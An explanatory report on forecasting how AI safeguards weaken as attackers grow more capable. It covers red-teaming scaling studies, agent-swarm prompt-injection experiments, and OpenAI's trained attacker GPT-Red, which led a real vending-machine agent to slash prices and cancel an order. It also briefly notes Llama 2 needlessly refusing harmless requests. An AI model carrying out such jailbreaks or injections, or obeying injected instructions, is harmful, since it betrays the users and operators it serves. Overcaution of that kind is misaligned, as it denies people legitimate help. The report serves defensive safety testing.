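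Unlike Mozilla, an AI company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. If it lets people download the model, it can't repair their copies.

Design changes may carry over better than individual repairs. A customer-service assistant with no access to payment records can't reveal them, however clever the jailbreak. Dangerous knowledge that the model has already learned is harder to protect this way, because the attacker needs only an answer in words and the model must still be able to answer other questions.

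## How much does a more capable attacker gain against an AI model?

In Mozilla's searches, the model, the tools and the effort all improved at about the same time. When the target is an AI model, researchers can keep the tools and effort fixed and change only the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They fitted a curve that predicts the attack success rate from the capability gap, which is the difference between the attacker's and the target's general ability.

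### Six hundred pairs of models

The attackers were 22 open models of very different sizes. The 29 targets also included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most models refuse to help with red-teaming, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law, and the extra training changed scores by at most four percentage points.

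The attackers used up to four published methods against 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request. A separate AI judge checked every answer afterwards, and a request counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept only the most successful method's result.

They found three trends:

- **More capable models attack better.** An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score.
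- **Success falls quickly once the target is more capable than the attacker.** It declined gradually as the target's score approached the attacker's, then dropped fast.
- **Attack success tracked social-science scores more closely than science scores.** The researchers suggest that psychology and persuasion help an attacker. The evidence for this is weaker, because a more capable model scores higher in nearly every subject.

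### From a gap to a success rate

Panfilov and colleagues did not simply subtract one score from the other. Going from 98% to 99% on an exam halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. They therefore converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The median curve across the targets is

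logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the target and the attacker both score 70%, the gap is zero, so the logit of the success rate is −0.79 and the rate is about 31%. If the attacker scores 85% instead, the gap is 0.89, the logit is 1.73 × 0.89 − 0.79, or about 0.75, and the success rate is about 68%.

The same formula gives these success rates for other pairs:

| Attacker's score | Target scoring 70% | Target scoring 80% | Target scoring 90% |
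|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 54% | 31% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 65% | 31% |

Each row follows one attacker as companies release more capable models. A human team that never changes is in the same position. Panfilov and colleagues modelled a human red-teamer as scoring 89.8%, which gives a success rate of 82% against a target scoring 70% but only 11% against one scoring 95%. If a developer hires the same testers every year, their success rate could fall because they have fallen behind the models, and the developer could wrongly conclude that its models are becoming safe.

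Each column follows one target as attackers improve. A model that a company released and then left alone is in this position, and its risk rises from 31% to 82% in the first column without anyone touching it. Better attackers also become freely available fairly soon. AISI found that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. (The curve contains no dates, so using it to set one would also require a forecast of how fast attackers will improve.)

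### How far to trust the curve

Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to one family of open models, Qwen2.5. The best evidence for the curve is that it also closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models, which they had left out of the fit.

But those commercial models all outscored every attacker in the study, the strongest of which scored only 62%, so every figure in the table above is an extrapolation. The study did include gaps as large as 0.89 in the attacker's favour, but only against weak targets. It included no tests of a strong model against a stronger attacker, which is the case a developer of a leading model most needs to know about.

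The scores are also not fully comparable. The researchers tested the open models without step-by-step reasoning, but took the commercial models' scores from published results. If the commercial models were allowed to reason step by step in those tests, their lead over the attackers was smaller than it looked.

The 31% figure for equal opponents depends on the requests and the attack methods. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated one method on a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, all the attackers succeeded more often, though the trends were similar. Better methods also let attackers succeed against models that were further ahead of them in capability.

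Four methods can't represent everything a skilled person would try. People reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, for example, which these methods did not do. The ranking of the four methods also depends on the target. PAP was the least effective overall but did relatively well against the better-protected models, and in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) it was the most effective attack on Claude Fable 5.1. TAP improves its attacks in steps, but 364 of its 670 successes against that model came at the first step, more than at all later steps combined.

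Four early Llama models from Meta did not fit the curve: the three Llama 2 models and the smallest model in the original Llama 3 release. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this came from their safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests too, and the Llama 3 model had apparently been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. A developer can therefore make a model much harder to attack than its capability would suggest, though in Llama 2's case this seems to have led to unnecessary refusals.

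AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* casts more doubt on the idea that capable models are naturally harder to break. It compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks that people wrote for a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, a curve based on the target models' ability accounted for 83% of the variation in their worst results, but only after the researchers excluded the four Llama models.

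The evidence is therefore stronger for the attacker's side of the gap than for the target's. Fortunately, a developer can measure its own model's resistance directly instead of inferring it from an exam score. It can't measure an attacker that nobody has built yet, so a forecast is more useful for the attacker's side.

### Stronger attackers against stronger targets

A newer experiment, reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used more capable models as both attacker and target. It studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads. The attacker is an outsider, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so the results may not apply exactly to jailbreaks.

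The Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which an attack succeeded if it got the agent to take a particular action unrelated to its task. They chose the actions at random and made them harmless, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. They also switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models. Each attacker was a group of 16 cooperating copies of one model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

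| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, but Gemini 4 Argon was much better, and the Flash results alone would have given little warning of the jump. If a tester had attacked Gemini 4 Argon with the best Flash model, all 100 scenarios would have held. By the rule of three, that attacker's success rate would have been below about 3% at 95% confidence. This bound was correct for the Flash model but did not apply to the stronger attacker, which broke 13% of the scenarios, and 34% when it had up to 320 attempts.

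The table also shows that an attacker's success depends heavily on the target's defences. When a model attacks itself, there is no capability gap, yet success rates range from 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did well on standard tests of ability, but even the weakest attacker broke them in more than 90% of scenarios.

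Both the stronger and the weaker attacker also did much better when they could keep a record of strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios without this record and 95% with it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against itself rose from 9% to 39%. A test that makes the attacker start afresh in each scenario could therefore greatly understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

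### An attacker trained for the job

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for a model trained specifically to attack, which could become much more dangerous than its general ability suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes such a model. GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied group of defending models, mostly with prompt injections. Training rewarded it for successful attacks and rewarded the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a finished base model.

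To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI recreated a public prompt-injection competition whose scenarios GPT-Red had not seen in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts either side made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more times. In another trial, on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training for it.

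GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported large improvements:

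- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- One class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

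The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke, while the 0.05% is the share of single attempts that worked, so the gap between them doesn't measure a drop in attackers' success. An attacker with many attempts could break far more than 0.05% of scenarios.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also trained on GPT-Red's own attacks, so its resistance to GPT-Red is a weak guide to its resistance to attackers with a different style. As OpenAI scaled up GPT-Red's training, it found new threats that broke existing models, and it plans to train stronger versions. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because OpenAI refuses to release GPT-Red, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). That is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can use GPT-Red to compare OpenAI's models with those of other companies. Kurakin and colleagues had the same difficulty with most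 other automated attackers, which their developers keep private for fear of misuse.

### When both sides spend more

GPT-Red helped OpenAI's defences catch up with one attacker. Whether defenders can keep up in general depends partly on how much each side gains from extra computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this mainly on classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. The defence was adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking a model and adding the attacks to its training data.

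On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The researchers then calculated how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size in this comparison, doubling the defender's computing less than doubled the computing the attacker needed, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled theirs.

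How much the attacker gains depends on the slope of the line relating the attacker's cost to the defender's adversarial training cost when both are on logarithmic scales. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the attacker's cost requires four times as much adversarial training, and raising it tenfold requires a hundred times as much. The slope describes how the costs grow, so it doesn't mean that an attacker must spend as much as the defender. A large company can still stay ahead of a small group by spending far more, and it has to train a model only once to protect all its users.

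Larger models were harder to attack when defenders put the same proportional effort into adversarial training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, defenders could eventually gain the advantage by making their models bigger as well as training them more. Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. Without adversarial training, one spam filter was easier to fool than a smaller one, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters.

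Adversarial training protected models best against attacks like those they had trained on. This protection carried over well to a weaker attack method. Large models kept most of their resistance when the form of the attack changed slightly, but no model reliably did after a bigger change.

These results apply better to the filters around a language model than to the language model itself. The largest classifier had about 12 billion parameters, and the study tested a single defence, while companies use several together. The study also increased the attacker's computing power without making the attacker more intelligent. A later attacker may have more computing power and a better model, and the better model would make each unit of computing power more productive.

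### Why breaking a model can take longer while attackers improve

AISI's experts provide the best-known record of how long it takes to break leading models. The times Davies reported come from two of their tests, six months apart, of safeguards against biological misuse. In the first, the experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. In the second, they took seven hours because they had to invent a new one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

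In 2026, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI provided, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The similarity to the earlier seven hours doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the two tests concerned different harms.

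The times also vary widely between models of the same age. Davies said some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Requests that a company had put less effort into blocking could take only 10 minutes, so the longest time a developer quotes applies only to its best-defended area.

How long a jailbreak takes depends on how hard the target is to break and how effective the team is, so attackers can improve a great deal without the time falling, as long as defences improve faster. If a target became 120 times as hard to break while the experts became three times as effective, they would still need 40 times as long. Companies have added training, live monitoring and quicker repairs, and AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money that companies put into them.

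The record also measures people's working time, but an automated search such as the one AISI published in early 2026 may take few hours of an expert's attention. If experts hand more of the work to AI, human hours could fall even when the total effort rises. A figure in hours therefore needs a description of the AI tools the team had.

Each new result in the record comes from current experts attacking a new target, so the record doesn't measure how well one unchanged system holds up as attackers improve. This is the most important gap for a developer who has stopped testing. AISI could fill it by keeping an old system running with its original safeguards and having each year's best attackers try to break it again.

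## How can a test allow for attackers that do not yet exist?

A developer can't test a safeguard against future attackers, but it can require the safeguard to withstand more than today's attackers can do. It can build in this margin in four ways. Testers can work with advantages that real attackers lack. They can attack an old safeguard with a new searcher to see how much the original test missed. They can test with increasingly strong searchers and extrapolate the trend. Or the developer can set its limit well short of the point where harm becomes likely. Each way involves a guess about how attackers will improve.

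### Giving testers an unfair advantage

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind approaches preventing misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it naive to conclude that outsiders will fail because the company's own testers failed, since an outsider may try much harder. To compensate, they would, for example, give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or make the filters less strict during the test.

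Each advantage stands in for a particular gain that attackers might make later.

| Advantage | Future gain it stands in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Leaks, and months of patient probing | Methods that insiders don't know either |
| An AI helper that never refuses | Open models catching up with today's best | Helpers better than today's best |
| One layer of defence switched off | A way past that layer | A way past the remaining layers |
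| Far more computing | Cheaper computing and richer attackers | Better ways of using it |

OpenAI reports that it sometimes gave its attacking model, GPT-Red, access to everything the target did after an attack, often with the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. Few outsiders could see that much. But inside knowledge can also narrow the search for attacks, because people who helped build a safeguard may miss the same things in testing that they missed in building it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing by a separate internal team or outside partners.

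Testers can prepare for attackers some months ahead by using an unrestricted copy of the developer's best model to help with red-teaming. If open models trail closed ones in jailbreaking by about as much as AISI found for hacking, attackers will have a roughly equivalent model in half a year.

When OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack its models, it switched off the layer of protections that normally surrounds them. It notes that the attacks therefore succeeded more often than real ones would. If a model holds up in such a test, that is strong reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol largely failed against biology attacks without its filters, and a failure like that shows how much depends on the filters but not how long they will last.

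Of a later attacker's advantages, extra computing is the easiest to convert into years. If the price of computing halved every two years, a test with eight times an attacker's budget would allow for six years of falling prices, but not for attackers who use the same budget better. OpenAI found that when one unrestricted model had a fixed number of queries to the target, refining an attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries. A test with eight times as many independent attempts could therefore achieve less than an attacker who learns from each reply.

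*AI Security Priorities* (2026), which discusses tests of AI companies' defences against theft and sabotage, says that organisations often give red teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack. Any advantage given to testers has to make up for those limits before it adds a margin against later attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will develop its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Reaching that goal would show that Anthropic's testers are ahead of today's outsiders, but not by how many months.

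### Attacking last year's safeguard with this year's searcher

Back-testing means checking a method of prediction against events that have already happened. For a safeguard, it means going back to a system that testers once approved and finding out what they missed. A study could work like this:

1. Keep a working copy of last year's complete system, including its filters and settings, and the full record of the original test.
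2. Repeat the original test with the original searcher or the closest available substitute.
3. Attack the same system with this year's searcher, using the same requests, budget and judge.
4. Count the requests that each searcher broke by any method, and compare the counts.

The repeat in step 2 separates the new searcher's advantage from what any second search would find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that questions whether red-teaming results are reproducible. Step 4 counts successes by any method because a searcher's best single attack can understate what the searcher can do. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found, for two families of attack, that the best version of an attack failed on some prompts where other versions succeeded.

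As a hypothetical example, the original searcher might break 6 of 200 requests across its two runs, and the new searcher might break 30. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise from 6/194 to 30/170, a factor of about 5.7, which the developer can use as a correction. If this year's searcher breaks 1% of requests on this year's safeguard, multiplying the odds by 5.7 gives a forecast of about 5% for next year's searcher. If it breaks none of 200 requests, the developer can start from the rule-of-three upper bound of 1.5%, which the same correction raises to about 8%.

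The correction is uncertain because the counts are so small. A rough 95% interval for the factor runs from 2.3 to 14, so the 5% forecast could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. A developer also can't tell from one pair of years whether the jump was typical. For that it would need several old safeguards and several generations of searcher, and it might choose to plan for the largest jump it had seen.

OpenAI's work on GPT-Red comes close to a back-test, because it set a 2026 attacker against GPT-5.1 in scenarios that human contestants had attacked in late 2025. GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time and the humans 13%, a 35-fold rise in the odds of success, but part of that rise came from better access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it could query the target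 and revise.

The same experiments show why a test needs a new searcher as well as a new target. When OpenAI replayed the human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked (the one apparent success was a grading error). In the same setting, GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of cases. A developer who replayed only the 2025 attacks would have reported perfect resistance.

OpenAI also saved copies of the attacker and the defender at different points in a training run and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender. A proper back-test needs this kind of grid of results, but this one covers a single training run instead of several years. GPT-Red had trained against a group of OpenAI's past models, an advantage that outside attackers wouldn't have, so its results may exaggerate how much the original testers missed.

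The correction from a back-test will be too large if developers have used their knowledge of last year's attacks to remove a general weakness, and too small if attackers have since gained a new kind of tool. Published jailbreaks may also have given this year's searcher information about the old system's weaknesses. Running the searcher with and without that information would show how much of its improvement came from the information and how much from greater skill.

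### Extending the trend from weaker searchers

Developers can test the same safeguard now with searchers ranging from weak to strong, then extrapolate the trend to a searcher stronger than any they have. Panfilov and colleagues' curve relating attack success to the capability gap is one such trend.

Take five searchers at equally spaced levels of ability, with success rates of 2%, 3%, 7%, 9% and 18%. Converted to logits, these rates lie close to a straight line. The forecast for a searcher at level x comes from extending the line, and the usual 95% interval extends on either side of it by

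t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

Here n is the number of searchers, m is their average level, S is the sum of the squared distances of their levels from that average, s measures how far the results scatter around the line, and t is a multiplier, larger for fewer searchers. The last term under the root grows as x moves away from the tested levels, so the interval widens.

| Level of searcher | Forecast success rate | 95% interval |
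|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongest tested) | 17% | 10% to 28% |
| 6 | 27% | 15% to 43% |
| 7 | 40% | 23% to 61% |
| 9 | 69% | 43% to 87% |

A developer who wants to allow for a searcher two levels above its best one should plan for 61%, the top of the interval, rather than the 18% it measured.

The interval covers random scatter but not the possibility that the line bends. One check is to leave out the strongest searcher and predict its result from the others. In this example, the first four results predict 16% for the fifth searcher, close to the actual 18%. Panfilov and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling their results and refitting the curve many times. Their check on commercial models used new targets, not stronger attackers, so it provides little evidence of how well the curve extends as attackers get stronger.

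Google DeepMind's prompt-injection experiment allows a harder test of extrapolating from earlier attackers. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, three successive Flash models succeeded in 21%, 18% and 30% of scenarios. If each release counts as one step, a straight line predicts about 32% for the next attacker. The next attacker in the experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 69%. The 95% interval included that result, but only because, with just three data points, it ran from almost 0% to almost 100%. When Gemini 4 Argon was the target, all three Flash models had a success rate of 0%, so there was no trend to extend.

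This kind of forecast depends on an assumption made by Shah and colleagues, that general AI capabilities will rise without large jumps as long as computing and research effort rise gradually. They set no limit on how fast this could happen in calendar time. Even if they are right about general capabilities, the ability to break one particular safeguard can still jump. In GPT-Red's training, some of the strongest and most complex kinds of attack appeared only late, after simpler ones had appeared and faded. A ladder of attackers that ended before that point would have shown no sign of them.

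The results also depend on the number of attempts. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the AI judge that picked its most promising prompts. A better judge raised the success rate when only the top prompt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted. A ladder that allows each searcher one attempt therefore measures the searcher's skill at choosing attacks as well as writing them.

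When stronger searchers aren't available, a developer can rank existing attacks by strength. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back entire sets of tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group and 89% in the best one. These attacks were unusually strong by design, but they all came from a searcher that already exists.

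### Safety buffers

AI companies already keep a margin for a related purpose. They test whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and set a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level because models improve between tests. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 measured this margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It planned a test after every fourfold increase and a threshold set a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. A model just under the threshold at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next.

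Current frameworks rely more on judgement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for this buffer, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. It may also update a threshold that a model has crossed if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That update is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a buffer protects less than a fixed one if the company can shrink it when a model reaches it.

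Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on written arguments about risk, which the company plans to publish in reports every three to six months. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. Because this minimum is based on an old safeguard, it doesn't rise as attackers improve. Anthropic expects to keep meeting a stricter standard, under which jailbreaks remain difficult to use reliably for long, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

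The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The requirement to consider past accuracy is a good reason to back-test, because a company can't know how accurate its old assessments were without rechecking them.

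Buffers work better for dangerous capabilities than for safeguards. A developer controls how fast it trains its own model and can pause to test it. More frequent testing allows a smaller buffer, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often they test. But a developer can't control how fast attackers improve, or pause their progress while it tests its safeguards.

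A buffer for a safeguard therefore needs an estimate of their progress. If attackers can afford to spend C on finding a jailbreak, and the cost of finding one falls by a factor of g each year, then a safeguard that has to last T years should today withstand a search costing

C × g^T

If C is $100,000, g is 4 and T is one year, testers should spend at least $400,000 without finding a successful attack. If g turns out to be 10, the same buffer lasts only about seven months. The hard part is estimating g, which for jailbreaks would have to come from back-tests.

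### How cryptographers choose a key length

Cryptographers have used this kind of calculation for decades. A well-designed cipher with a key of k bits has 2^k possible keys, and if the best attack is to try them all, each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, worked out how long a key must be to stay safe until a chosen year. They started from the judgement that the 56-bit keys of an old American standard, DES, had been adequate for business use in 1982. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The key length needed in year Y is then

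56 + (Y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

rounded up to a whole number of bits. RSA, a widely used system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs much longer keys. For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better factoring methods would halve the cost of an attack every 18 months.

| Year | Ordinary cipher | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 72 bits | 1,028 bits |
| 2020 | 86 bits | 1,881 bits |
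| 2050 | 109 bits | 4,047 bits |

The margin has held up well against publicly known attacks. The RSA factoring record set in 2020 was for an 829-bit number, shorter than the key length recommended for 2002. Standards bodies use such estimates to set deadlines for retiring shorter keys. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013.

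This works because cryptographers can calculate how much work the best known attack takes and can easily increase it. Adding ten bits to a key makes trying every key take about 1,000 times as much work, while the user hardly notices. An AI developer has no comparable setting. Making a filter stricter tends to block harmless requests as well, and nobody can calculate how much work it adds for an attacker. Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key, so their calculation already includes the inside knowledge that AI testers count as an advantage.

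Even so, new methods have proved their estimates wrong. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a message protected by a 129-digit RSA number, with an estimate that breaking it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers broke it in 1994 after about eight months, using faster computers and much better factoring methods. In 2022 Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new NIST standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. They used mathematics that SIKE's designers had not expected to apply, so no plausible allowance for faster computers would have covered the attack.

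Quantum computers threaten RSA in a similar way. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a large enough quantum computer to factor numbers efficiently, so making the key longer adds far less protection than it does against ordinary computers. The estimated size of the computer needed to break a 2,048-bit key has also fallen, from 20 million quantum bits (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) to under a million (Gidney, 2025). A NIST draft of November 2024 proposes to disallow RSA after 2035 and replace it with methods of a different kind.

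### Attacks that no tester can conceive

A larger budget of attempts helps only if the searcher has some chance of producing the attack on each attempt. Even a tiny chance is sufficient, given enough attempts.

All four margins can miss a new kind of attack. An insider with unlimited computing still has to think of it. A back-test measures past surprises, and the next one may be larger. If the searchers in a ladder share a blind spot, a projection to higher levels will have it too. A buffer measured in dollars assumes that attackers will keep buying the same kind of search. OpenAI acknowledges that even GPT-Red may miss new scenarios or classes of attack that people would find.

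Testers with different training and habits are less likely to share blind spots. A developer can also keep a replacement defence ready. In March 2025 NIST chose a second encryption method, HQC, as a backup for its main defence against quantum computers. The two methods depend on different mathematical problems, so an unforeseen attack that breaks one may not break the other. An AI developer could likewise prepare a filter that works on a different principle from the one in use. It would first have to check that the same jailbreaks don't defeat both filters, and it could test only jailbreaks that someone had already found.

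## When does more testing cost more than it is worth?

A developer could always pay for a larger margin, so it has to decide when another hour of testing isn't worth the money. Under a rule that Okumoto and Goel gave software engineers in 1980, testing stops when the next hour would cost more than it is expected to save. Testing saves money because a fault usually costs more to repair after release than before.

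### The release rule

Okumoto and Goel took the expected number of finds from their reliability growth curve. Consider again the safeguard whose curve levels off at 32 weaknesses, with finds halving every 100 hours. Suppose an hour of testing costs $500 and each weakness left in place costs the developer $20,000 on average. (These prices are invented, like the others in this section's worked examples.)

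| Hours of testing so far | Finds expected in the next hour | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | $4,400 |
| 100 | 0.11 | $2,200 |
| 200 | 0.055 | $1,100 |
| 300 | 0.028 | $550 |
| 400 | 0.014 | $280 |

The saving falls to $500 at about hour 315, when 3.6 weaknesses remain on average. Under the rule, testers leave these in place because finding them would cost more than it would save.

Dalal and Mallows published a version in 1988 that doesn't require the total number of faults. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains its simplest form. If testers find each remaining fault at a rate of μ per hour and have found k faults after t hours, the estimated number left is k/(e^(μt) − 1). With f as the cost of an hour's testing and c as the extra cost of a fault left in place, testers should stop as soon as

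c × μ × k/(e^(μt) − 1) ≤ f

The expected number of faults left is then f/(cμ), however many there were at the start. A program that starts with more faults is tested for longer but ships with about as many. In a simulated example with 1,250 bugs, where finding a bug before release saved a fifth of a day's testing costs, the rule ended testing on day 82. Testers had found 989 bugs, and the formula's estimate of 261 remaining bugs was correct. The simulation used the formula's own assumptions, so the formula may be less accurate for real software.

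The costs of testing and of release can include more than wages and repairs. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) counts business lost through delay as a cost of testing, and customer dissatisfaction as a cost of release.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

These rules assume that every remaining fault will eventually cause a loss. A security flaw causes a loss only if an attacker exploits it before the developer fixes it, so finding it first is worth the probability of such an attack multiplied by the loss. In the example, $20,000 could represent a 5.7% chance of losing $350,000.

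The 5.7% comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that other people discover 0.87% of a stockpile of secret flaws within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% within 14 years. At a steady 5.7% a year, the 14-year figure would be 56%, which suggests that some flaws are much harder to rediscover than others.

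In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) first estimated that different people separately report 15% to 20% of flaws a year. But Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice. After correcting for this, Herr and colleagues found duplicates for 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

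RAND studied a small private collection of flaws that its owners kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to developers, which may have been easier to find. Herr and colleagues also stopped counting once a fix became public, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Neither study measured how often attackers make the same discovery.

### Rediscovery with AI

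Reports from 2026 suggest that AI has made duplicate bug reports much more common. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works with the Linux kernel's security list, as saying he sees duplicates every day, "something that never happened before". According to new Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. These are maintainers' impressions, not careful counts, but Bagnall's estimate of a third covers only the short time before a bug is repaired and is still far above RAND's 5.7% in a year.

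Controlled tests show that cheap models can repeat many discoveries if they are given the right files. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on files containing 95 flaws that an AI system had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. Twelve passes shared among three models found 70, for $66 in total. Choosing the files in advance removed much of the work, and the researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system made the original discoveries. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, however, no model reliably found a flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered, even when given only the function containing it.

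A newer model can also make hard-to-find flaws easy to find. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 265 past code changes that had each introduced or failed to remove a security flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol found 148 of the flaws. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 144 of those and 58 of the 117 that the older model had missed. The estimated cost per review fell from $0.74 to $0.60. Each model ran only once, so some of the 58 may reflect luck, but luck alone probably wouldn't lead the newer model to find 58 more flaws while missing only 4 that the older one had found.

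Not every discoverable flaw leads to an attack. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks using only 14, or 1.3%. This rate may not hold for flaws that developers haven't found, because it covers only published flaws and detected attacks.

The table applies these rates to the example, keeping the loss at $350,000 and treating each rate as the chance that an attacker finds and uses a given weakness.

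| Chance of a successful attack per weakness | When to stop | Weaknesses left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (VulnCheck) | Hour 101 | 16 |
| 5.7% (RAND) | Hour 315 | 3.6 |
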